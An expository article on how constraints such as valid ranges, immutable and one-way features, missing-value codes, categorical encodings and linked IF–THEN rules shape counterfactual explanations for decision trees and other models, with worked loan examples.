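# Constraints on counterfactual explanations: valid ranges, one-way changes, user restrictions and search among training instances

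## Counterfactual search as a constrained problem

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's input would have had to differ for the model to produce a different decision. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, give the stock example of a bank that turns down an applicant with an annual income of $30,000, where the explanation is that an income of $45,000 would have secured the loan. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to give people reasons for an automated decision, grounds to contest it and some limited advice for the future, without exposing trade secrets or other people's data.

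Here, "counterfactual" refers only to the model. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, a study of insurance pricing, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) warn against reading it as a causal claim, because the altered input reflects statistical associations the model has learned, which may not hold for changes made in the real world.

Many inputs would reverse a decision, but most are useless as explanations because they differ from the original in too many ways. The usual remedy is to search for the smallest change that reverses the decision, which is an optimisation problem. Mathematically, it is the same problem as finding an adversarial example, an input altered as little as possible to fool a classifier. An attacker keeps the change small so that nobody notices it, while a loan applicant prefers a small change because it takes less effort.

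### The optimisation problem

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write the search in this form, with s standing for the original input:

minimise E(x; s) over all x, subject to T(x) = y, c(x) = 0 and d(x) ≥ 0

The source instance s is the input whose decision needs explaining, such as a rejected applicant's data. It is a list of feature values, and x is any other list of the same length. T is the model (a decision tree in the paper), and y is the target class, here "approve". If T(x) = y, then x is valid and counts as a counterfactual for s.

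E(x; s) is the cost, or distance, which is zero when x and s coincide and grows as they move apart. Its exact form depends on the application, since changing the size of a loan is easier than changing one's level of education. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada therefore advise weighting each feature by its range and by how hard it is to change.

The remaining two terms, c and d, are vectors that hold the constraints, with one entry per rule. For the rule that a salary cannot be negative, the entry in d is the salary itself. For an upper limit of 120 years on age, the entry in d is 120 minus age. If race has to keep its source value, the entry in c is the difference between the race in x and the race in s. The feasible set contains the inputs that satisfy every rule and receive the wanted decision, and the search returns the one with the lowest objective value.

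Current work keeps this formulation with small variations. Fernandes Machado and Huang work with an insurer's model that predicts a number, so they replace the target class with a range and require the predicted claims to stay below a ceiling. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, require the score of the target class to exceed every other score by a small margin, which rules out ties. They compare four exact methods that solve this same problem and differ only in how they encode it for a solver.

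### A loan example

An applicant to a bank has a salary of 30, a debt of 12 (both in thousands of dollars) and an age of 40. The bank uses a small decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of threshold tests into end points, called leaves, that each assign a decision. The tree rejects anyone with a debt above 12. Of the others, it approves everyone aged 36 or under (leaf A). It approves people above 36 if they earn at least 45 (leaf B), or if they earn less than that but owe no more than 2 (leaf C). The applicant is over 36, earns less than 45 and owes more than 2, so the tree rejects the application.

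The cost of a change is

|salary change|/10 + |debt change|/5 + |age change|/5

so that $10,000 of salary counts as much as $5,000 of debt or five years of age. The cheapest point in each approving leaf changes only what that leaf requires:

| Leaf | Cheapest point (salary, debt, age) | Change | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30, 12, 36 | four years younger | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| B | 45, 12, 40 | $15,000 more salary | 15/10 = 1.5 |
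| C | 30, 2, 40 | $10,000 less debt | 10/5 = 2.0 |

Leaf A wins, and the unconstrained answer to the applicant is to become four years younger.

That answer is useless as recourse, the usual term for changes a person can make to get a better decision. For someone auditing the tree, though, it is the most informative of the three, because it shows that a 36-year-old with identical finances would get the loan. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) argue that explanations for an audit should be as faithful to the model as possible, while advice must also respect what the person can change.

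Ruling out an impossible change requires a constraint, because weights express only how hard a change is. Suppose age were weighted more heavily, so that one unit of distance was two years instead of five. Leaf A would then be at distance 2.0, and the salary rise would be the nearest option. But an otherwise identical applicant aged 37 would need to lose only one year, a distance of 0.5, and would again get the absurd advice to become younger.

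### Four kinds of constraint

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada add constraints step by step for one person from the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The source instance is a 25-year-old machine operator whom the tree places below that threshold. With no constraints, the closest counterfactual changed the man's race, native country and capital losses. After they fixed race, native country and sex, the search returned a different education, a marriage and one hour less work per week. They then ruled out changes to education, marital status and relationship, assuming the user did not want them. This time the search returned a federal job in the armed forces and tiny changes in capital gains and losses.

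The two rounds of constraints are imposed for different reasons. People cannot change their native country, whereas many could marry but would rather not do so just to change a classifier's prediction. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada distinguish constraints intrinsic to the problem from those a user sets for a particular explanation. They also list a constraint for categorical variables such as occupation, which they represent as a group of 0/1 variables, exactly one of which must equal 1. Another constraint restricts the counterfactual to a discrete set of instances, such as the tree's training data.

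Their intrinsic group is broad. It contains limits that follow from what a variable means, such as a nonnegative salary or a pixel brightness between 0 and 1, but also the rules that race stays the same and that age does not fall, which depend on the person's present values. It helps to split these apart, and to place the 0/1 encoding rule with the natural limits, since it too only describes what a legitimate value looks like. The result is a slightly different list of four:

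- natural limits, which define the valid range of each variable;
- immutable features, which keep their source value, and one-way features, which may only rise or only fall from it;
- user-specified constraints, such as an applicant's refusal to change her marital status or to wait more than a few months;
- discrete-set constraints, under which the counterfactual must be one of a listed set of instances.

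*Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) similarly divides constraints by origin, taking global ones from domain experts and local ones from end users. Three other distinctions apply across these kinds.

### Absolute and relative constraints

An absolute constraint, such as "age lies between 0 and 120", allows the same values for everyone. A relative constraint allows values that depend on the source instance. For example, "age may not fall" requires an age of at least 40 for a 40-year-old applicant and at least 63 for a 63-year-old.

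*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021), a system for computing counterfactuals at interactive speed, builds this distinction into the problem. It requires the counterfactual to lie in both a set P, which is common to all applicants, and a set F(s), which the system computes for each source instance. Khouna and colleagues also use two sets, one of which depends on the source. However, the two papers use "plausible" differently. Schleich and Zhang call the members of P "plausible" when their features make sense in the real world, whereas Khouna and colleagues reserve the word for inputs in regions that the data support well. An input can therefore respect every natural limit and still be implausible in the second sense, because it does not resemble real data.

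### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint excludes any input that violates it, while a soft constraint keeps the input and adds a penalty to its cost. Suppose the loan search added a penalty p for each year of lost age instead of forbidding the loss. The cost of leaf A would be 0.8 + 4p. For any p below 0.175, this is still less than the 1.5 of leaf B, so the advice would still be to turn 36.

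Soft constraints suit limits that can be exceeded slightly. *CARE* (2021) contrasts the rule "fix the race" with a wish to keep a bank balance between $5,000 and $10,000, where a small overshoot may be acceptable. Its method gives the two rules different weights but adds both to the objective that the search minimises, so even the rule on race is technically a preference with a large penalty. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) instead imposes hard restrictions on immutable and one-way features, while treating closeness to the source and a small number of changes as preferences.

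*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) calls a constraint hard if domain experts supply it and soft if an algorithm infers it from data, but includes both in its objective as penalties. The labels "hard" and "soft" alone therefore do not determine how a method behaves.

Even the target decision can be a soft constraint. Fernandes Machado and Huang tested a genetic algorithm called MOC, which treats reaching the target as one objective alongside closeness, few changes and plausibility. On 1,000 driver-insurance records, the model gave the target decision for only 74% of MOC's proposals, compared with 100% for each of the other three methods.

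### Separable and linked constraints

A separable constraint applies to a single feature, while a linked constraint relates several. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, write both in terms of the change a in each feature. Their separable constraints include a = 0 for a number of dependents that must stay the same and a ≥ 0 for a feature that can only increase. If a longer account history must bring a commensurate increase in age, the constraint is a(history) ≤ a(age), and checking it requires both features. Markou and colleagues have a similar rule that a higher degree requires a higher age, and *PACE* (2026) describes directional and relational rules.

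The loan tree shows why the difference matters. Every condition in its leaves concerns a single feature, and the cost is a sum with one term per feature, so the lowest-cost point in each leaf can be found one feature at a time. Suppose that reaching a salary of 45 takes three years. The lowest-cost point in leaf B then moves to a salary of 45 at age 43, and its cost rises from 1.5 to 2.1. Of the two routes that do not lower the applicant's age, paying off debt now has the lower cost, at 2.0. Advice that ignored the link between salary and age would have wrongly recommended raising the salary. Linked rules are also harder for the solver to handle.

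### What a constraint does to the cost

Adding a hard constraint can leave the minimum cost unchanged or raise it, but never lower it. Let F be the feasible set before the addition and F′ the feasible set after it. Every member of F′ satisfied the old rules as well, so it already belonged to F, and the search over F had already taken it into account. Hence

min over F′ of E(x; s) ≥ min over F of E(x; s)

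The two sides are equal exactly when some member of F with the minimum value already satisfies the new constraint. If F′ is empty, its minimum is infinity by convention, and the inequality still holds. Fernandes Machado and Huang prove this result for a constraint that allows only inputs about which the model is sufficiently certain, but the argument holds for any constraint.

In the loan example, a rule that age may not fall excludes leaf A and raises the minimum cost from 0.8 to 1.5. Adding any salary ceiling below 45 then excludes leaf B, leaving only debt repayment, at a cost of 2.0. If the applicant also cannot bring the debt down to 2, the feasible set is empty. A rule that debt may not rise does not change the minimum cost at any stage, because none of the three lowest-cost points raises debt.

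On real data, too, some constraints barely increase the distance to the nearest counterfactual, while others increase it greatly. Using the Adult dataset and a decision tree that tests one feature at a time, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that constraining 7% of the features raised the average squared distance only from 2.05 to 2.07, but constraining 14% raised it to 26.10. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) studied 500 people from the same dataset whom a random forest, a model that combines many trees, had classified unfavourably. When they measured distance by the total size of the changes, the nearest counterfactual changed the age of 20.4% of these people, and forbidding any change of age roughly doubled the distance for that group. When they counted only the number of changed features, the increase was 9%,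 because another feature could often be changed instead of age. The effect of a constraint therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on the model.

The inequality applies to one source instance and to the true minimum, so published averages can appear to break it. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada searched among existing records of email spam, the average distance fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as they added constraints. But the share of cases with any answer also fell, from 32% to 17%, so the two averages describe different groups of emails. Results from approximate solvers can also appear to break the inequality. If the reported distance for an instance drops after someone adds a constraint, the earlier search missed a better answer. Khouna and colleagues note that approximate methods for tree ensembles can overshoot the true minimum more than tenfold.

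E measures only distance, so a higher E does not necessarily mean a worse explanation. In Fernandes Machado and Huang's driver-insurance data, recommendations that met the certainty constraint changed 2.69 features on average, compared with 1.40 without the constraint, but they also cut the predicted frequency of claims by 61% rather than 26%.

Kothari and colleagues distinguish inherent constraints, which apply to everybody, from personal constraints, which individuals would add if asked. Adding constraints can only shrink the feasible set, so if no counterfactual exists under the inherent constraints, none exists once personal constraints are added. An auditor can then conclude, without interviewing anyone, that the person has no way to change the model's decision. But an applicant who has a counterfactual under the inherent constraints may lose it once her personal constraints are added.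 Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend such audits for showing that a model does harm, but not for certifying that it is safe.

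## Setting the valid range of each variable

A solver handles salaries, ages and pixels alike as plain numbers, so whoever sets up the search has to write down the natural limits of each variable:

| Variable | Permitted values | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary, debt, cholesterol level | zero or more | x ≥ 0 |
| Age in years | 0 to about 120 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 120 |
| Hours worked per week | 0 to 168 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 168 |
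| Brightness of a greyscale pixel | black to white | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Number of dependents | whole numbers from zero | x is 0, 1, 2, … |
| Occupation | one category from a list | one 0/1 column per category, summing to 1 |

A variable's valid range depends on exactly what the column records. Zero is a valid minimum for a salary but not for self-employed income, which can be negative in a year of losses. Similarly, a debt of −3 is invalid if the column records the amount owed, but valid if it records a card balance, since a customer may have overpaid. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that the valid range of each pixel value in a colour image depends on the colour space.

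Rounding a count to a whole number can move a counterfactual out of its leaf in the decision tree. Suppose a leaf requires at least 2.5 open credit accounts. Thresholds like this are typical because tree-learning programs usually split halfway between two observed values. For someone with fewer accounts, the nearest point in the leaf has 2.5, which Python's standard rounding sends to the nearest even number, 2, outside the leaf. It is safer to round the lower limit up to 3 and any upper limit down, and to discard the leaf if no whole number remains between them.

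### Limits from meaning and limits from data

Many methods take the limits from the data instead. Karimi and colleagues require each numerical feature of a counterfactual to stay within the range observed in the model's training data and to keep its type, so that an integer stays an integer. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026) uses the observed minimum and maximum of each feature in clustering, where a counterfactual is a small change that moves a record from one group of similar records to another. The regions defining these groups can extend to infinity, so a search without bounds could end far from any record. DiCE, an open-source library for generating counterfactuals, also takes its permitted ranges from the training data by default. Users can override them or, as DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training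 data* demonstrates, enter ranges and categories by hand.

The Adult census records show how the two approaches differ. Ages there run from 17 to 90, weekly hours from 1 to 99 and capital gains from 0 to 99,999. Limits taken from meaning admit values that are possible but absurdly remote, such as a salary of a billion dollars or an applicant aged 119. Limits taken from the data exclude those, but they also exclude every 91-year-old. If the source instance is a 93-year-old, the data range forces the search to make her three years younger, and if another rule forbids lowering her age, the feasible set is empty before the model has played any part. (Meaning can exclude real people too: Jeanne Calment lived to 122.)

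Data ranges also inherit the errors in the data, since one mistyped salary can stretch the range a hundredfold. Such an error also distorts the distance between the original and the counterfactual in methods like that of Karimi and colleagues, who divide each numerical difference by the feature's range. With the Adult ranges, a $10,000 change in capital gain counts as much as a 7.3-year change in age, because each is a tenth of its range. A single extreme record would make every ordinary change in that feature look small.

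It is usually sensible to limit a variable by both its meaning and the range of the data. The limits set by meaning apply to everyone, without exception. The data range is a tighter limit that guards against extrapolation, widened where necessary to include the source value. If the data run from m to M and the source value is s, the valid range is from min(m, s) to max(M, s), restricted to values within the limits set by meaning.

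However the ranges are set, they form a box with one interval per feature, and the box contains many combinations that no record resembles. For example, a 17-year-old with a doctorate falls within every range in the Adult data. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim mention an alternative, the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull excludes some of the unrealistic combinations, but each feature's valid range then depends on the values of the others, so a method can no longer treat the features one at a time.

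### Negative codes for missing values

A data range is only as good as the column it comes from, and many columns contain numbers that are not measurements. The best-known example in this field is the HELOC dataset, 10,459 applications for home equity lines of credit that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a contest on explainable models. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, describes its feature for the months since the applicant's latest delinquency, meaning a late payment. It holds either a number of months or one of three codes:

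- −7 means that a condition was not met, for instance because there were no delinquencies;
- −8 means that there were no usable accounts or inquiries;
- −9 means that there was no credit bureau record.

If the lowest recorded value for "months since the latest delinquency" is −9, a range taken from the data would allow impossible values such as −5 months. Requiring the value to be zero or more would exclude applicants who have never paid late, because their recorded values are negative.

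The codes also need checking feature by feature. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) compared the codes with repayment rates and found that −7 had nearly opposite meanings in the two features that use it. For months since the latest delinquency, it most likely meant no delinquency in the past seven years, so the researchers replaced it with 84 months. For months since the latest credit inquiry, a feature that excludes the past seven days, it meant an inquiry within those days, so they replaced it with 0. Treating −7 as "missing" in both features would have discarded a favorable sign in the first and an unfavorable one in the second.

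Common ways of cleaning the data do not reliably solve this. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a missing-value rate of 5.6% for HELOC and removes those values. That figure matches the 588 rows in which every feature is −9, so the other two codes may well have stayed in. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), a public copy without those rows, is described as treating all three codes as missing, but its summary lists no missing values in any column. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026) still fed −7 and −8 into its trees as ordinary values. This may not harm prediction, since a tree can split the codes off from the other values, but a counterfactual search over the same trees could stop at a number between a code and a measurement. Listing the smallest values in each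 column before deriving any range takes a minute and is well worth doing.

Russell's remedy is to separate the codes from the measurements. Each feature becomes one numerical column v and several 0/1 indicators, one for "ordinary value" and one for each code. In simplified form, with measurements from 0 to U, the constraints are:

d(value) + d(−7) + d(−8) + d(−9) = 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ U · d(value)

Exactly one indicator is on. If that indicator represents a code, the second constraint forces v to 0. Otherwise, v may take any value up to U. Every solution therefore corresponds to a possible entry in the original table. This encoding turns HELOC's 23 features into 56 columns.

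A value can be a possible entry and still be useless as advice. In some of Russell's automatically generated explanations, rejected applicants would have been accepted if the share of their revolving credit in use had been −9 rather than 57, but −9 is the code for having no bureau record. A change from such a code to an ordinary value is informative. One applicant would have passed with an external risk estimate of 72 rather than −9, so the missing estimate alone explained the rejection, and the applicant knew exactly what to supply. A search for recourse should therefore normally allow a feature to change from the missing-record code to an ordinary value, but not the reverse.

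### Rescaled inputs

Many models receive standardised inputs, from which a program has subtracted the mean before dividing by the standard deviation. The limits have to go through the same calculation. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the mean brightness is 0.1307 and the standard deviation 0.3081, figures that a contributor to *MNIST mean and std*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum, computed from the 60,000 training images. The range from 0 to 1 therefore becomes

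(0 − 0.1307)/0.3081 ≈ −0.424 to (1 − 0.1307)/0.3081 ≈ 2.821

In *MNIST data processing*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, a user measured the same range directly in the rescaled images.

If someone forgets this step and leaves the limits at 0 and 1, even the source image violates them, because its black background has the value −0.424. The search then has to lighten the whole background to 0.13 on the original scale and dim every stroke to at most 0.44. The same mistake is harder to spot in a table of numbers. If the bank's applicants have a mean salary of 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a salary of zero becomes −2.5, and the rule "x ≥ 0" excludes every salary below the average.

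In colour images, each channel may have its own mean and standard deviation, and so its own limits. The figures for two channels in *Re-normalizing images*, another PyTorch thread, give ranges of about −2.12 to 2.25 and −1.80 to 2.64. A contributor to the thread suggests avoiding this problem by letting the optimiser change the original image and treating the rescaling as the first step of the model. The limits then stay in units that people can read and check.

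### When the bounds change the answer

The limits usually make no difference for axis-aligned trees, a common kind of model in which each test concerns a single feature. Every leaf of such a tree is a box. If the cost is also separable, the lowest-cost point in a leaf leaves each feature alone when it already satisfies the leaf's conditions and otherwise moves it to the nearest edge. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada express this solution as the median of s, l and u, where s is the feature's source value and [l, u] is its interval in the leaf. It holds for any separable convex cost that is zero at the source and never negative.

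Such a move cannot take a feature out of range, provided that the source is in range and the leaf contains at least one point that is in range. Let [L, U] be the permitted range, and let v be the value of the feature at that point, so that v lies in both intervals. There are three cases:

- If s lies between l and u, the feature does not move, and s was in range to begin with.
- If s is below l, the feature moves up to l. Then L ≤ s < l ≤ v ≤ U, so l is in range.
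- If s is above u, the feature moves down to u. Then L ≤ v ≤ u < s ≤ U, so u is in range.

The same argument applies to every feature, so the limits only serve to discard leaves that contain no permitted point. Standard tree-learning programs rarely produce such leaves because they build leaves around training records. In the loan tree, none of the three closest points has a negative salary or debt, although the search had no rule against either.

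The proof requires the permitted values to form an unbroken interval. Suppose a HELOC feature has the code −8 in the source instance, and a leaf requires a value of at least −3.5, halfway between −7 and 0. The median formula moves the feature to −3.5, which is not a meaningful value, even though the leaf contains legitimate values from 0 upwards. Integer variables have similar gaps between their values, which is why the inward rounding above is needed.

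The guarantee also disappears once a single condition involves several features. Suppose the bank replaces its tree with a linear rule and approves anyone for whom

salary − 3 · debt ≥ 40

The applicant, with a salary of 30 and a debt of 12, scores 30 − 36 = −6 and needs another 46 points. Only salary and debt can change, at the same cost as before. One unit of cost corresponds to either $10,000 more salary, which adds 10 points, or $5,000 less debt, which adds 15. Reducing debt always adds more points per unit of cost, so an unbounded search changes only debt. It lowers debt by 46/3 = 15.33, to −3.33, at a cost of 3.07.

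An obvious repair is to clip the answer afterwards, that is, to replace the impossible debt with the nearest permitted value, zero. The score is then only 30, and the bank still rejects the application. If the search includes the limit from the start, it lowers debt to zero for 36 points and obtains the remaining 10 from salary:

| Method | Salary | Debt | Score | Cost | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
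| No bounds | 30 | −3.33 | 40 | 3.07 | approve, but impossible |
| Clipped afterwards | 30 | 0 | 30 | 2.40 | reject |
| Bounds in the search | 40 | 0 | 40 | 3.40 | approve |

The clipped point has the smallest distance of the three, so ranking the points by distance alone would put it first, even though it is the only one that doesn't receive the desired decision. Running the model again on each repaired point would reveal this. Clipping during a search is a different technique, and it can work if later steps restore the desired decision.

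Correcting types and ranges after the search can fail, as Karimi and colleagues found when they compared their own method with two older ones. Feature Tweaking, a method for trees and forests, never returned a counterfactual with proper types and ranges, so they modified it to move its candidates into the permitted domain before choosing the nearest. On a single decision tree, the modified version found an acceptable counterfactual for 68% of 500 people in a credit dataset and 74% in a dataset on pretrial bail, but for nobody in the Adult dataset. Actionable Recourse, which works on linear models, covered everyone in the first two datasets. On Adult, even after the researchers rounded its answers, it covered only 18% or 0.4%, depending on the distance measure. Their own method covered everyone in all three datasets because it includes types and ranges in the search. Adult mixes integers,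 real numbers, ordered levels and unordered categories, as loan applications do. This mixture makes it an unfavourable test for the older methods, and the public code for Actionable Recourse did not support features with several exclusive categories.

### Categories

One-hot encoding, the usual way to represent a category, uses a group of 0/1 columns of which exactly one equals 1. Ordered levels, such as stages of education, sometimes use a "thermometer" code instead, in which the third of five levels is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. In this code, no 1 may follow a 0.

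A search that ignores these rules can return impossible values. Russell recalls that Wachter and colleagues, working with law school data in which race was 0 or 1, often obtained values such as −0.7. They worked around this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the result closer to the original instance. This works for one binary feature, but Russell estimates that the HELOC dataset would require about four million runs.

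Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested relaxing the rule, letting each column take any value from 0 to 1 as long as the columns sum to 1, and then rounding the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. In their experiments, the rounded answer could be far from the best one and could fall outside the wanted class.

Both faults appear if the bank's linear rule adds 10 points for owning a home and a full switch from renting to owning counts as a distance of 0.9. A renter with a salary of 36 and no debt is 4 points short. The relaxed search can gain those points with a salary rise, at a distance of 0.4, or with 0.4 of a home, at a distance of 0.36, so it picks the fraction of a home. The renting column is then 0.6 and the owning column 0.4, so rounding makes the person a full renter again, who is still rejected with the original score.

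A renter with a salary of 34 is 6 points short of approval. The relaxed search sets home ownership to 0.6, a change with a distance of 0.54, instead of raising the salary, which has a distance of 0.6. Rounding this time produces a homeowner, whom the bank approves, but the distance is then 0.9, 50% more than for the salary rise.

A penalty has the same weakness. DiCE includes a weight that encourages a categorical variable's columns to sum to 1, but 0.6 and 0.4 also sum to 1. Enforcing the rule exactly avoids this. In an axis-aligned tree with a separable cost, one can try each category and keep the lowest-cost one that the leaf allows. Where features interact, a mixed-integer solver, which handles continuous and whole-number variables together, can enforce the rule. Such problems are hard in the worst case, but personal data seldom have many categories. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada turned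 Adult's 12 features into 102 columns, and their exact search with an oblique tree, whose tests combine several features, still took less than a second per person.

### In range but not realistic

Keeping every variable within its valid range doesn't ensure that a counterfactual looks like its new class, as is easy to see with images. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada trained an oblique tree on MNIST and searched for the smallest change that would make it classify, for instance, a 2 as a 0. They kept each of the 784 pixels between 0 and 1, so every result was a valid greyscale image, but the altered 2 still looked like a 2. The average squared distance from the source image was 0.63, while changing a single pixel from black to white gives a squared distance of 1.

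Penalising the total size of the changes produced large changes in a few pixels, whereas penalising their squares produced faint changes over most of the image. In both cases the altered pixels lay in arbitrary places. A third distance penalised changes less when neighbouring pixels changed together. It was combined with a one-way rule that let the search only add ink in one variant and only erase it in the other. The changes then formed local patches, but the images were still hard to tell from their sources and did not look like the target digit.

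Tighter limits taken from the training data did not help either. Sixty-nine pixels, mostly in the empty margins, are black in every training image, so their observed range is the single value 0. Fixing those pixels at 0 left the average distance at 0.63.

The same thing can happen with models other than trees. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) used a convolutional neural network that classified 99.46% of test digits correctly, and measured distance with a formula designed to match human judgements of similarity. Their counterfactuals also looked almost identical to the originals. The researchers treated these counterfactuals as adversarial examples and as evidence of how easily the network could be fooled.

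Valid ranges don't ensure that a counterfactual image looks like a digit, because a range restricts each pixel separately, while a digit is a pattern across many pixels. Almost every image within the permitted ranges is visual noise, and the smallest change that crosses the model's boundary need not produce anything close to a real 0. Searching among actual images does give recognisable digits, but they are much farther from the original image. A search that can generate new inputs needs a separate measure of plausibility. For example, *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* adds an outlier score for credit applicants, which compares how densely the data surround a proposed point with how densely they surround its neighbours.

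## Fixing what cannot change and what can change in only one direction

A valid range is the same for every applicant. Fixed and one-way features also need limits, but these come from the applicant's own record. If s_j is the value of feature j in the source instance and x_j its value in the counterfactual, the rules are:

- x_j = s_j for an immutable feature, such as race;
- x_j ≥ s_j for a feature that can only rise, such as age;
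- x_j ≤ s_j for a feature that may only fall, such as debt, if the advice should not encourage borrowing.

Fernandes Machado and Huang treat the first rule as an axiom. In their view, a procedure that breaks it does not offer recourse, because it would require people to change who they are rather than what they do. They had to extend two of the four public programs they tested, WhatIf and NICE, to keep immutable features fixed.

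*ElliCE* (2026), a recourse method designed to withstand small differences between models, treats one-way rules as a special case of range limits. Education, for example, may range from its present level upwards. An immutable feature then has a range containing only its current value. The earlier result about ranges in axis-aligned trees also applies here, because the source value always lies inside the permitted range. Fixed and one-way rules can rule out a leaf, but they never change which point in a remaining leaf is closest to the source.

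For the 40-year-old loan applicant, the rule that age may not fall excludes leaf A, which is why the minimum cost rose from 0.8 to 1.5. Freezing age has the same effect here, because neither of the other leaves requires a change of age.

When a model combines features in one condition and one of them is fixed, any change needed to meet the condition must come from the others. Under the linear rule salary − 3 · debt ≥ 40, the lowest-cost answer was to clear the debt and raise the salary to 40, at a cost of 3.4. If the debt had to stay at 12, the salary would have to rise to 76, at a cost of 4.6.

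A rule must also cover every column that records the same fact. The version of the Adult data that Karimi and colleagues used records education twice, as a number and as an ordered level, so a rule on one column leaves the other free to change. Adult's relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so a search with sex fixed can still assign "wife" to a man.

### Features that do not fit either rule

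The right rule depends on what exactly the column records:

| Column | How it can change | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | rises by one every year | x ≥ s |
| Highest qualification | rises after study | x ≥ s, with a matching rise in age |
| Ever defaulted on a loan | never from yes to no | x = s |
| Defaults in the past seven years | falls as old defaults expire | may fall, with a matching rise in age |
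| Years in present job | rises with time, returns to zero with a new job | neither direction excluded |
| Marital status | anything except a return to "never married" | a list of permitted changes |

Even for age, the standard example of a one-way feature, a one-way rule can allow impractical counterfactuals. Suppose a different tree approved only people aged 60 or over. The rule x ≥ 40 would allow a counterfactual in which the applicant is twenty years older. This describes the model correctly but is useless to somebody who needs a loan now. The rule prevents age from decreasing but doesn't limit how far it can increase. An upper limit such as s + 1 would, though only the applicant knows how long they can wait.

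A person's level of education can rise, but this takes time. Markou and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that recommends that a candidate obtain a degree within two months. This recommendation satisfies the rule x ≥ s because the rule does not account for time.

*ElliCE* treats historical records as immutable. This is right for a column that shows whether somebody has ever defaulted, because a past default cannot be undone. But lenders often see only a limited period. In the United States, credit bureaus generally have to delete a default after seven years, so the number of defaults on file can fall. An applicant whose only default is six and a half years old would benefit from knowing that it will disappear in six months, but an explanation cannot include this if the column is frozen.

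The length of someone's employment can increase or decrease. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe an applicant who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for six more months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is easier. If a better-paid job is available immediately and the applicant needs the money now, raising income is the more useful option. However, changing jobs also resets the length of employment to zero, so the applicant may be refused credit despite the higher income.

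### Rules that tie features together

Several of these cases need a rule that links two features, usually with age standing in for the passage of time. Schleich and colleagues built a small language for such rules into their system, GeCo. Each rule has the form IF conditions THEN consequence, and it may refer to both the source instance and the counterfactual. The IF part is optional, so "gender stays the same" and "age may not fall" are rules too. Their linked example, in the notation used here, is:

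IF x_education > s_education THEN x_age > s_age + 4

GeCo first inserts the source values into the rule. For a woman aged 22 with education level 3, the rule becomes "if education is above 3, age must be above 26". GeCo then searches by making random changes and keeping the best candidates. If a change raises her education to level 4 but leaves her age at 22, the candidate breaks the rule, and GeCo draws a new age above 26 from the values in its database rather than discarding the candidate.

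The rule's inequality is strict, so a person whose age the bank records in whole years must become at least five years older, although Schleich and colleagues describe the rule as adding four years. The rule also requires the same minimum increase in age for one more level of education as for several, so it would allow a school leaver to earn a doctorate in five years. It rightly doesn't require more education when age increases, since people can grow older without studying.

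GeCo's rules must be acyclic. Each rule gives an arrow from every feature in its IF part to the feature that its THEN part sets, so the rule above gives one arrow, from education to age. The rules are acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. GeCo can then repair the features in the order of the arrows. Education has its final value by the time GeCo reaches age, so no later repair can break the rule again.

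If the rules form a cycle, the repairs may never end. Suppose one rule requires at least one more year of experience for every $2,000 of extra salary, and another requires at least $3,000 of extra salary for every additional year of experience. A candidate with $6,000 more salary then needs three more years of experience. Those three years raise the required salary increase to $9,000, which in turn requires four and a half more years than the original, and so on. Although each rule looks reasonable alone, no raise can satisfy both.

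Users can avoid cycles by writing a rule as a prohibition, "IF this combination occurs THEN 1 = 2". Since 1 never equals 2, the rule excludes the combination without producing any arrows that could form a cycle. But it also gives GeCo no feature to repair, so the system can only generate candidates and discard those that break the rule.

### Rules and causal models

An IF–THEN rule tests whether a proposed combination of changes is acceptable. A causal model is a set of equations for how some features determine others, and it predicts what else will change when a person acts.

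Suppose the loan applicant takes a degree to earn 45, and a rule requires the counterfactual to add three years to the applicant's age. The point with a salary of 45, a debt of 12 and an age of 43 satisfies the rule, and the tree approves it. But a causal model might also predict that the applicant will borrow 8 to pay for the degree, raising the debt to 20. The tree rejects everyone with a debt above 12, so the bank would turn the applicant down again.

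Side effects can also help. In Barocas and colleagues' example, an applicant who waits for a raise also gains length of employment, and so may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, calculating changes of income and career together.

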